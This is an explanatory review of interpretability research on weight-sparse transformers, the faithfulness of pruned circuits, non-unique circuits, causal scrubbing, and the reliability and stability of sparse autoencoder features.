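The successful descriptions of weights can show more than a label for the whole neuron. A neuron in Drori's sparse model appears to detect verbs of speaking, such as "whispered". Some of its input weights raise its activation on such verbs, while others lower it on verbs of thinking, such as "believed", which might otherwise activate it. But the descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what the network does with it, so even a collection of correct descriptions does not yet explain how the model reaches an answer.

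### Connecting a sparse model to a dense one

To study an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a set of "bridges" between the two. Before each attention and MLP layer, one half of a bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's channels, and the other half translates them back.

Part of the training rewards accurate translation of activations between the dense and sparse models. Another part runs the two models as a hybrid. The dense model processes the text up to some layer, a bridge translates its activations, and the sparse model finishes the computation. In other runs, the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes. In both cases the hybrid is trained to match the dense model's predictions, which pushes the sparse model to do comparable work in comparable layers. Training uses only hybrids that switch once, because two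 models with L layers can be mixed in 2^L ways, which is too many to cover.

A bridge then lets researchers test a channel of the sparse model on the dense one. For the quotation task, they measured how much the channel for the type of mark changes when a double quote becomes a single one. They added to the dense model

strength · (a_single − a_double) · d

where the two a's are the channel's activations in the two cases, d is the direction that the bridge assigns to it, and the strength runs from 0 to 1. The dense model had read a double quote, but its probability of closing the string with a single one rose steeply. In a second test, they edited a channel that indicates whether a line began with a word such as "while", which calls for a colon at the end. The dense model's prediction moved in the expected direction, but less strongly.

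The dense model evidently contains a direction that influences the choice of quotation mark, and the sparse model helped find it. This doesn't establish that the dense model uses the same circuit as the sparse one. The bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, as Gao and colleagues point out, and a direction can steer an output even if the model normally computes that output another way. The results cover two hand-picked channels in a four-layer model, and Gao and colleagues rightly call them preliminary.

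### The cost of sparse training and attempts to scale it

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of the same capability. Setting weights to zero saves little time, because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. On the H100, a widely used chip, the units for dense matrix multiplication are about 16 times as fast as the general-purpose ones that can handle scattered weights. The training method also computes updates for weights that are currently zero. Better software could reduce the overhead, but Gao and colleagues do not expect networks with such scattered connections ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

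Researchers also could not scale the models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge. On the more complex tasks, concepts remained spread over several nodes that also did other work, though less so than in dense models. Much wider networks might separate the concepts, or a small amount of overlap might be useful to a network. Even if the method scaled, a circuit for a complex behaviour would be very large at the level of single neurons and channels, and people might need automated tools to read it. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the computation remain unexplained even in the small models.

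Gao and colleagues nevertheless hope to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and to look for its recurring mechanisms in stronger dense models. To save compute, others start with a dense model. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) extracts circuits from trained transformers, and *Interpreting LM parameters*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, splits a language model's weights into simpler components.

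The largest models in this line of work have sparse activations rather than sparse connections. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Before every MLP layer, they inserted a bottleneck that represents the residual stream with a few active entries from a large fixed dictionary. A formula generates the dictionary's directions as needed, so they don't have to be stored or loaded. The larger model needed 20 billion tokens to reach about the same loss as a dense model trained on 3 billion, and they estimate the total cost of training at 8 to 14 times that of a dense model.

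Mack and colleagues report that these models matched or outperformed a dense transformer with a sparse autoencoder on several measures, including how precisely researchers could steer the output. The later layers receive only what passes through the bottleneck, so the active entries are certain to be the ones the network uses. But the connections between entries are dense. The experiment suggests that sparse activations are practical in models with more than a billion parameters, but it doesn't show whether models that large would still have circuits as small as the one for quotation marks.

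## Is a small circuit what the network really computes?

Gao and colleagues combined two kinds of sparsity. The first is the zeros among the weights, which are there whenever the model runs. The second is the small circuit for closing a string, which the researchers selected afterwards by fixing every node outside it at its average value. The model never ran like that in training. The result therefore shows that 12 nodes are enough to close a string in the altered model, but further evidence is needed to show that the intact model closes strings in the same way.

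### How a search can build a mechanism

Suppose a model chooses between "she" and "he" by adding up three signals, and a positive total favours "she".

| Signal | Female name | Male name |
|---|---|---|
| P | +2 | −2 |
| Q | −2 | +2 |
| R | +1 | −1 |

Nodes P and Q always cancel, so the answer depends on R, which a chain of ten other nodes computes. A search for the smallest circuit will keep P and set Q and R to their average of zero, because that one node is enough to give the right pronoun. The resulting explanation, that P detects the gender and picks the pronoun, leaves out Q, which cancels P's output in the intact model.

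Testing whether P is necessary does not expose the mistake. Removing P from the intact model leaves Q and R, which add up to −1 for a female name, so the model picks "he" and P looks necessary as well as sufficient.

A real model has thousands of nodes and vastly more possible circuits. Gao and colleagues ran 256 searches with different settings for each model and task, and the circuits improved greatly as they searched. They also rescaled and shifted each circuit's final scores to fit the task, and say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

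In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou, Lan and colleagues took image classifiers with random weights and learned only which weights to delete, without training the weights themselves. On handwritten digits, where guessing is right 10 per cent of the time, the best resulting network reached 95.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 97.7 per cent for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network with four convolutional layers reached 65.4 per cent, compared with 75.4 per cent for ordinary training. Scaling up the remaining weights to make up for the deleted ones raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy to 71.7 per cent.

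This result goes further than the lottery-ticket claim. Frankle and Carbin trained the surviving weights, so their result is about how well a subnetwork can learn. Zhou and colleagues never changed the surviving weights individually, so the network's ability to recognise digits came entirely from the choice of deletions. They describe masking as a form of training. But they could choose among 266,000 weights in the digit network, and their masks deleted at most 89 per cent of them. A search for a dozen nodes has much less freedom, so the experiment shows that selection can create a mechanism but doesn't show how often this happens in language models.

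### A circuit for a task the model does not do

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori's replication of Gao and colleagues' work, looked for such invented mechanisms in two-layer transformers trained on short stories. The sparse models mostly had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable. One task was to complete prompts such as "when mia was at the park," with "she" or "he". Drori then created a nonsense version of this task, in which the correct completion was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one.

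About 30 nodes were enough to bring the loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95 per cent for the nonsense word. The real task took about 10 nodes. Parts of the nonsense circuit may well be genuine, since it depends on the name's gender, which the model represents. But the search created the link from gender to "when" or "is".

The circuit for the real task is smaller than the one for the nonsense task, which suggests that the model already had some mechanisms for the real task. Even so, a 30-node circuit would be weak evidence of anything in these models. A nonsense task can serve as a matched control for circuit size, much as networks with random weights do for sparse autoencoder scores.

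Drori also compared the circuits with the intact model node by node. In one pronoun circuit, all the information passes through a single attention head. In the intact model, this head attends strongly to the name. The circuit contains none of the nodes that compute this pattern, so the head's attention is spread evenly over the text. The circuit still works because the only remaining nodes that determine what the head copies are strongly active on names and nearly inactive elsewhere. Someone reading the circuit would conclude that the model averages over the whole text, when the head attends strongly to the name.

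Pruning can also change what a node responds to, because a node computes its activation from other nodes, and most of those no longer vary with the input. One node in a circuit for question marks distinguishes questions from statements after pruning but not before. Another node's activation at the end of the sentence indicates the gender of the first name after pruning, but does not depend on that name in the intact model. Drori's remaining example is less serious. That node's activation is negative on female names after pruning and positive on male names before, so it is higher for male names in both cases, and a constant shift could explain the change.

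### Right answers from the wrong rule

The most informative test used prompts with two people, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which should continue with "him" because the pronoun refers to the first person. In the prompts used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so two rules gave the right answer.

| First name | Second name | Match the first name | Take the opposite of the second |
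|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him |
| Rita | Alex (male) | her | her |
| Rita | Mia | her | him |

The intact model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 89 per cent when the genders differed and 81 per cent when they were the same. If it had relied mainly on the second name, it would have failed on the same-gender prompts. Drori ran the search 100 times, varying the random starting point and the order of the data, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. The resulting 77 circuits met the usual standard for a circuit, but many used a rule that fails on same-gender prompts, giving the correct pronoun a probability near zero.

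The second name may still have a small influence in the intact model. If the two rules added their contributions to the log-odds of the right pronoun, probabilities of 89 and 81 per cent would imply about 1.8 from the first name and 0.3 from the second. A circuit built on the second name would then represent a minor influence as the whole mechanism. This is a rough calculation from averages, and same-gender prompts may be harder for other reasons.

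### How normalisation lets a few nodes replace many

Layer normalisation can amplify the effect of the few nodes in a small circuit, because it divides the residual stream by its overall size before later parts of the model use it. Suppose that 20 nodes each add 0.5 in the direction of the right word, in a stream of size 50. Their total of 10 becomes 10/50 = 0.2 after normalisation. Suppose a search then keeps two of the 20 nodes and removes nearly everything else, which shrinks the stream to size 5. The two nodes add only 1, but 1/5 is also 0.2, so they have the same effect as the original 20.

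Drori found that the stream did shrink after pruning. Drori then recorded the divisors in the intact model and used them in the pruned model. In the example, the two nodes would then produce 1/50 = 0.02. With the divisors frozen, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

On the same-gender prompts, freezing made circuits generalise better in the model with 3,072 entries in its residual stream but worse in the one with 1,024. Drori tuned the search settings separately for each model, so luck may explain part of the difference. Frozen divisors prevent a few nodes from standing in for many, but they don't steer the search towards the first name rather than the second.

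### Zero or the average?

Drori replaced the removed nodes with zeros because this usually gave much smaller circuits than replacing them with averages. In hindsight, Drori thinks averages might have been more faithful, though the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. Another researcher, commenting on the post, reported that averages generally gave smaller circuits than zeros.

Gao and colleagues used averages, so these failures may be less common in their circuits, but averages do not rule them out. In the example with P, Q and R, the search found the wrong circuit even when Q and R were set to their averages.

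The choice of ablation method can also change which part of the network seems responsible. In *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, zero ablation identified one head as the source of a feature, but mean ablation did not. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identified six ways ablation experiments differ and re-examined three published circuits. When tested more precisely, two of them were much less faithful than reported.

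*Optimal ablation for interpretability* replaces each removed part with the constant that gives the lowest loss, and obtains smaller circuits that perform better. Given Drori's results, smaller size and better performance are not enough to show that the circuits are more faithful. The same doubt applies to the results of Draye and colleagues, who tried zero and mean ablation and reported whichever gave smaller circuits.

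Gao and colleagues defend averages by arguing that unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than they help. That is plausible for nodes removed at random, but a search favors the exceptions, where removing nodes helps. Their argument against the common alternative, inserting activations from a paired prompt, is better. In their task about a variable's type, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Swapping activations between them leaves the name intact, so the search can leave out the nodes that copy it. Averaging removes the name, so a circuit must include those nodes to succeed.

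### One behaviour, many circuits

More than one circuit in a network may get a perfect score. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network so small that they could test every possible circuit in it. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly.

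Méloux and colleagues then tried to read each neuron as a logic gate. XOR can be computed as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", which involve different intermediate steps. On average, 536 assignments of gates fitted each circuit's activations. The numbers overstate the variety, because a circuit with a superfluous neuron counts as a separate one. But they also report that choosing the sparsest circuit did not leave a single explanation. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

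Language models are too large to search exhaustively, but Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found very different circuits for the same task in GPT-2. The task is to continue a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" with "John". After finding one circuit, the researchers searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections between components, and each gave the right answer every time with all other connections set to zero. The circuits shared 96 connections, about twice as many as random selections of the same sizes would share.

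The penalty was not the main cause. In 20 ordinary searches from different random starting points, the circuits had 987 connections on average, but only 20 appeared in every circuit. Two older search methods were also unstable. One gave different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed the order it considered the attention heads in, and the other when they changed the names in the prompts.

Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. If an answer depends on the sum of many small contributions, many subsets of them will have nearly the same sum. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 contributions out of 100, and any subset whose sum is on the right side of the threshold gives the right answer.

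The researchers conclude that several mechanisms are active in the model at once, but their evidence does not rule out that the searches assembled some of these mechanisms rather than found them. When they removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, even though 93 per cent of the second circuit's connections remained. If the second circuit were a separate working mechanism, the model should still have performed the task, unless that mechanism depended on the 96 connections the circuits share. The fall in accuracy is also not independent proof that the first circuit is necessary, because the search had rewarded sets of connections whose removal breaks the task.

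The circuits became more consistent when the search required them to reproduce the model's probabilities for all possible next words instead of only the right answer. The least similar pair then shared 34 per cent of their connections instead of 6, while the average size rose from 320 to 499. Chen and colleagues consider this consistency only apparent, since the larger circuits also preserve parts of the output unrelated to the task. But for explaining a model, its own output is a better target than the right answer. A search with this target would also not favour a circuit for Drori's nonsense task.

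Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, someone who only wants to predict or control a model may find several circuits acceptable, provided each works on the intact model. Drori's circuits for the wrong rule don't meet that condition.

### Comparing circuits across sparse and dense models

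If sparse training led different models to the same circuit, that would suggest the circuit is more than an accident of the search. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. They used three random seeds at each of five levels of weight sparsity (0, 25, 50, 75 and 90 per cent zeros).

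They mainly compared a dense model with one that had 75 per cent zeros. They listed the ten most important attention heads in each and divided the number of shared heads by the number of distinct heads across both lists. The result was 0.666, equivalent to the lists sharing eight heads. But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by the order in which it stored the heads, which favoured the same head numbers in both models. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.028, or roughly one shared head for every two comparisons.

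For groups of connections, the overlap was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for a random choice that favoured high-scoring groups. Repeating the extraction on a single model gave an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, slightly above the 0.75 to 0.77 that a random baseline reached at 75 per cent sparsity. Sheng and Fu therefore ask researchers to report their tie-breaking rule and a random baseline along with any overlap.

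Separately trained models can have the same mechanism in different heads, so low overlap between the two models does not show that they solve the task differently. The experiment is also a limited test of sparse training, because even the sparsest model kept 10 per cent of its weights, about 100 times the share in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models.

The circuits did better in one causal test. For proofs that combine several rules, Sheng and Fu identified the nodes that were in the combined proof's circuit but not in the circuits for its separate rules. Ablating these nodes in the 75 per cent sparse model lowered accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5 per cent to between 29.5 and 94 per cent, depending on the task. Accuracy on the separate rules stayed at 99.5 per cent or more. The circuits had therefore correctly identified nodes that mattered specifically for combining rules,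 though on some tasks ablating them had little effect.

### Tests that would catch an invented circuit

Drori attributes the unfaithful circuits to the pruning method and draws no conclusion about training with sparse weights. Some of the evidence for sparse training doesn't depend on how small a circuit the search can find, such as the whole model's mistakes with brackets and the tests of single weights in *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*.

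The 16-fold difference in circuit size depends on whether the models really use the circuits found. Gao and colleagues used the same search on sparse and dense models, but the comparison may still be unfair. Sparse models are usually much wider, so the search has more nodes from which to assemble a circuit that the model does not use. Drori suggests developing a search that also checks for faithfulness, then repeating the comparison.

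The simplest check is to test a circuit on prompts that weren't used to find it. This would rule out the circuits that follow the second name, but only if someone thinks to include prompts on which the two rules disagree. It would not rule out a circuit that always gives the same answer as the model but computes it differently.

Another proposal, from the discussion of Drori's post, is to have an adversary (a second optimisation) choose which nodes outside the circuit to remove and which to leave running, instead of removing them all at once. The adversary tries to make the loss as high as possible. The table shows this idea and the next one applied to the circuit that consists only of P.

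| What happens to Q and R | Total for a female name |
|---|---|
| Both at their average, as in the original search | +2 |
| Both left running | +1 |
| Q left running, R at its average | 0 |
| Each set to its value on some other text | −1, +1, +3 or +5 |

The adversary would choose the third row, where the model can no longer distinguish "she" from "he". Only circuits that include R, the signal that determines the answer, pass whatever the adversary chooses. Removing random subsets would also reach this case eventually. This kind of test rules out circuits that work only because everything else is switched off. Without limits, the adversary could exploit random noise to make a faithful circuit fail, so the proposal requires it to make one choice for a whole batch of texts.

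*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, describes causal scrubbing, a method that tests the interpretation of the nodes as well as their selection. According to Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a hypothesis about a mechanism implies which activations can be replaced with their values on other inputs without changing the behaviour. If a node in the string circuit records only the type of quotation mark, its activation on a text with a double quote should be replaceable with its activation on any other text with a double quote. If a node is irrelevant under the hypothesis, its activation should be replaceable with its value on any text.

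If this were done to the circuit with only P, Q and R would each take their values from separate random texts, and the model would pick the wrong pronoun a quarter of the time (last row of the table). Causal scrubbing would also detect when a description of a node leaves out something the node carries, such as its exact strength. But a hypothesis that treats every node as relevant and every difference in activation as meaningful would pass automatically, so the test is informative only for explanations that simplify.

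Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully meet this standard. Replacing a node's activation with another that should mean the same thing preserved performance on some tasks but not others. Circuits also held up much less well when arbitrary activations, rather than averages, were inserted into the supposedly irrelevant nodes.

Attribution graphs trace influences between learned features on a single prompt. Drori expects them to be more faithful because researchers do not prune them directly for low loss, but wants someone to check. However, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that a cross-layer transcoder, one of the tools used to build these graphs, can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gives the same output.

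## Are the features in a sparse dictionary clear because they are sparse?

Attribution graphs and much other recent work on circuits are built from the entries of sparse dictionaries. If an entry doesn't mean what it seems to mean, a circuit built from it will be misleading. People found the entries of early dictionaries far easier to understand than neurons, and sparsity was the obvious explanation. Later experiments tested that explanation by keeping the sparsity and replacing the network, or part of the autoencoder, with random numbers.

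### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of latent activations z, and the decoder uses these to rebuild the vector:

z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec

The list z is usually much longer than x. Each row of W_enc determines when one latent is active, and the corresponding column of W_dec is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. In the L1 form, training minimises

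|x − x̂|² + λ · Σ |z_i|

Suppose x contains a single direction with strength *a*, and one latent represents it. The loss is (*a* − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = *a* − λ/2, or at z = 0 if *a* − λ/2 is negative. With λ = 0.2, a strength of 1 becomes 0.9 and a strength of 0.08 becomes 0. The penalty therefore sets weak activations to zero and shrinks stronger ones by λ/2.

The top-k form avoids the shrinking. It replaces the penalty with a top-k rule and trains on the reconstruction error alone:

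z = TopK(W_enc · x + b_enc)

Two popular variants let the number of active latents differ between tokens. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. The training objective in all these methods favors accurate reconstruction with few active latents and has no term for whether a latent is meaningful. People or language models label the latents after training.

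### The first comparison with neurons

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues produced the best-known evidence for sparse dictionaries from human ratings. They trained a dictionary of 4,096 latents on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer, and one of the researchers then rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. Many polysemantic neurons look clear when you read only the texts that activate them most, so the rater also judged examples of weak and moderate activation. The study collected 412 ratings for 162 latents and neurons.

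The median rating was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A rating above 8 meant a unit was quite interpretable, and 0 meant the rater could not form a hypothesis. Latents also did better in automated tests. When Claude used a description to judge which tokens a unit makes more likely, it was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

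The difference is large, but it is based on the ratings of one person, who helped write the paper. The researchers also left out 460 latents, 11 per cent of the dictionary, because they were never or almost never active. Weak activations fitted the descriptions less well than strong activations did.

The comparison also mixes the effect of sparsity with the effect of having more units. The dictionary had eight times as many latents as the layer had neurons, so each latent could respond to a narrower range of inputs. For example, a smaller dictionary of 512 latents, the same as the number of neurons, had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits, while the dictionary of 4,096 had three. Ratings of the smaller dictionary would have separated the two effects.

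Bricken and colleagues compared their dictionary with one trained on a network whose weights they had shuffled. The shuffled network's dictionary contained many latents for single words, and others that were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX documents or code. The team could not interpret this second group and concluded that training had given the real network a richer structure.

### Clear latents in networks that have learned nothing

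Automated scores often fail to show this difference in larger models. Heap and colleagues trained top-k autoencoders, with 32 active latents per token, on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To randomise a model, they either replaced all its weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, did the same but kept the trained embeddings, or used the model as it was before training. They used a language model to describe 100 latents from each autoencoder and then, in the fuzzing test, to judge whether marked tokens fitted the descriptions.

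In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower, which agrees with what Bricken and colleagues saw in their one-layer model.

In another control, the most informative about sparsity, Heap and colleagues kept the trained network but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred. The scores fell almost to chance, even though these autoencoders also used 32 latents per token. Sparse activity is therefore not enough to make latents clear. The activations must also contain some regularity that a sparse code can capture and a description can express.

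Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses about where this regularity comes from in a random network. The first is that the text already has it. If the input is a mixture of a few features, x = D · s, where D holds the feature directions and s is mostly zero, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives

W · x = (W · D) · s

The sparse list s stays the same when the directions change, so an autoencoder can still find it. The second hypothesis is that the network makes its inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise through a small random network and found that an autoencoder could describe the output with nearly as few latents as it needed when the input was sparse. Ordinary word vectors also became easier to code sparsely after passing through such a network.

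They do not settle which explanation matters more in transformers. The noise control suggests that the text is essential for the scores, since any structure a network adds to noise is unrelated to particular words.

The latents of trained and random networks differ in content. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spread across tokens. In trained models the spread increased from layer to layer, while in random ones most latents remained tied to one or a few tokens. A latent for one word and a latent for an abstract idea can get the same automated score, so the average score does not show what training added. For this reason, they do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. They also mention a chess experiment in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Useful chess concepts, such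 as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the way words are.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Another way to test the scores is to keep the trained language model and randomise the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did this for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). (The group includes the three researchers who built the sparse transformer described earlier.) They compared fully trained autoencoders with three partly random kinds. The first had a frozen decoder, so its latents wrote to random directions. The second had a "soft-frozen" decoder, which could move only a limited distance from its random starting point. The third had a frozen encoder, so random numbers largely determined when each latent was active.

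Fully trained and partly random autoencoders had similar headline scores. For interpretability, they scored 0.90 and 0.87. In probing, which tests how well a classifier can recognise a concept from a single latent, they scored 0.72 and 0.69. In causal editing, which aims to change one fact about a subject without changing others, they scored 0.72 and 0.73. But the partly random scores do not all come from the same autoencoder, as the results for one layer of Gemma show.

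| BatchTopK autoencoder, L0 of 160 | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The two kinds with a restricted decoder are also less random than they sound. Interpretability scores and probing depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and these autoencoders had a trained encoder. The soft-frozen decoder had some freedom as well. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, which allows

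new direction = 0.8 · (random start) + 0.6 · (any perpendicular direction)

A random direction in a space of 2,304 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so a soft-frozen latent could still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a latent has practically no chance of pointing very close to a given feature, but a latent can carry information about a feature without pointing very close to it. Their results with a tighter limit are harder to explain this way. When each latent had to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to its random starting direction, it could reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with a perpendicular feature, yet the causal editing score was still 0.68.

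The frozen encoder, which is the better random baseline for interpretability, did much worse. Only about 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5. All four autoencoders had the same number of active latents, so this is a second case where equal sparsity did not produce equal clarity, and much of the difference came from what the encoder had learned.

The small gaps are informative only if they exceed the noise in the tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated standard tests on a fixed autoencoder for the same Gemma model, changing only the random choices made during testing. A difference between two single scores was reliable only if it was at least 0.016 for interpretability or 0.035 for probing with one latent. By that rough standard, the gap of 0.03 is reliable for interpretability but could be noise for one-latent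 probing. For probing with five latents, the smallest gap in the table is 0.05, well above the threshold of 0.012. In their own tests, Korznikov and colleagues found that full training was significantly better in about two thirds of comparisons on probing and causal editing.

Training therefore raises the interpretability score, but by much less than one would expect if a high score required a dictionary of true features. Chanin could check several other tests against artificial data with known features, but not the interpretability score, because such data contain no language to describe. Nobody has yet shown that dictionaries with higher interpretability scores match the true features more closely.

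### Good reconstruction without the right features

Korznikov and colleagues could check the features directly on artificial data. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and L0. Some features were much more common than others, as in language. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones. Plain top-k recovered 43 per cent.

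When all features were equally common, the contrast was even greater, with Top-k recovering 99.9 per cent of the 3,200 features and BatchTopK recovering 3. The two methods aimed for the same average sparsity and differed mainly in how strictly they enforced it, so neither L0 nor reconstruction quality can show whether a dictionary is right.

The artificial data were easier than language because the features occurred independently, but they may have been harder because the active features were more crowded. There were 20 in 100 dimensions, compared with 160 active latents in Gemma's 2,304, though nobody knows how many features are active in Gemma. Top-k also had no clear advantage on real activations, where its partly random versions again came close to the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

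### How sparse should a dictionary be?

If sparsity itself made latents clear, the sparsest dictionaries should be the clearest. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed in toy experiments that setting L0 too low mixes correlated features, and they looked for the same mixing in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Since nobody knows the true features of these models, the researchers measured how much the directions in a dictionary overlap. For example, the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0. If each also includes some of a third feature, so that they become (1, 0, 0.3) and (0, 1, 0.3), the similarity rises to 0.08.

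The average overlap increased sharply when L0, the number of active latents, fell below about 200, and probing worked best at about the same value. Many published autoencoders use fewer than 100 active latents, so they are probably too sparse. The mixing also involves features that seldom occur together. For example, a latent for French poetry may contain a negative component of a "Harry Potter" feature, so increasing the latent could push the model away from that unrelated subject.

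The overlap measure is better at ruling out bad L0 values than at finding the best one. In one layer of Gemma, it was nearly flat over a wide range of values. A single L0 may not suit the whole dictionary, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that at an L0 of 750 some latents were active too often and others too rarely. They also did not test human understanding, for which probing accuracy is only a substitute.

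Absorption is another reason not to make dictionaries as sparse as possible. It occurs when a specific latent fires in place of a more general one on some inputs. Chanin and colleagues studied it in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2. They trained classifiers to recognise a word's first letter from a few latents. Two latents worked much better than one for "L", so the dictionary had split that feature, but a second latent hardly helped for "N". They then measured how often a letter's latents failed to fire because another latent had absorbed the letter.

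Splitting was more common in sparser dictionaries, and absorption was more common in wider and sparser ones. A split feature may still be easy to understand, as when separate latents respond to uppercase and lowercase letters. Absorption is more harmful because it leaves hidden exceptions.

In *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark with thousands of known features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found that allowing more active latents (a higher L0) raises recall but lowers precision. The dictionary detects more of a feature's true occurrences but also produces more false alarms. The best sparsity therefore depends partly on whether missed occurrences or false alarms matter more to the user.

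### Does a dead unit make a network harder to understand?

*Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* (Roy, Misra and Singh, March 2026) makes the strongest claim that sparsity harms interpretability. The researchers attached sparse autoencoders to networks that compress and rebuild small artificial images. During training they reduced the number of active units from 500 to 50, out of 8,192. By the end, 34 per cent of the units were dead on a set of simple shapes, and 63 per cent on a set of coloured scenes. With an L1 penalty instead, the figures were 42 and 91 per cent. They call this an interpretability collapse.

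A unit counted as dead if it was active on fewer than 0.1 per cent of images. Halving this threshold hardly changed the result, so most of these units were almost unused. An unused unit is wasted capacity and needs no explanation, so the important question is whether the remaining units are harder to understand.

Roy and colleagues tried to measure this by counting "specialised" units, whose activity has mutual information above 0.5 with one property of the image, such as its shape or colour. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity tells us about another. It cannot exceed the information in the unit's own activity, which is small when the unit is rarely active. An on-off unit that is active on 1 per cent of images contains only about 0.08 bits, so it fails the test even if it responds perfectly to one rare combination of shape and position. The measure is therefore biased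 against sparse units, however clear they are.

The reported counts don't clearly show a collapse either. For the simple shapes, one table gives 1,188 specialised units at the final sparsity, while another gives 1,188 at the start and 328 at the end. For the coloured scenes, the number fell from 905 to 328, but the number of live units also fell, so the specialised share changed only from about 11.6 per cent to 10.7 per cent. The experiment shows that strong sparsity can leave much of a dictionary unused, but it provides little evidence about understanding because no people took part in the evaluation.

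### The same data, different latents

If a dictionary contained the network's real features, training it again from another random starting point should give the same latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that retraining often gives different ones. With 131,000 latents for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent appeared in both runs. Top-k autoencoders were less stable than L1 autoencoders, even at the same sparsity. They therefore regard a dictionary as one useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

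In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-k autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of runs. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none, with few in between. The average is higher than in Llama, possibly because the dictionary and model are smaller.

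The unstable latents were sparser than the stable ones, active on an average of 0.18 per cent of tokens compared with 0.44 per cent, but they had lower interpretability scores. Their descriptions mentioned substrings in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents, whose descriptions more often referred to phrases. These results count against the idea that the sparsest latents in a dictionary are the easiest to explain. They don't prove that rare activity made the unstable latents less clear, because the two groups also respond to different kinds of things.

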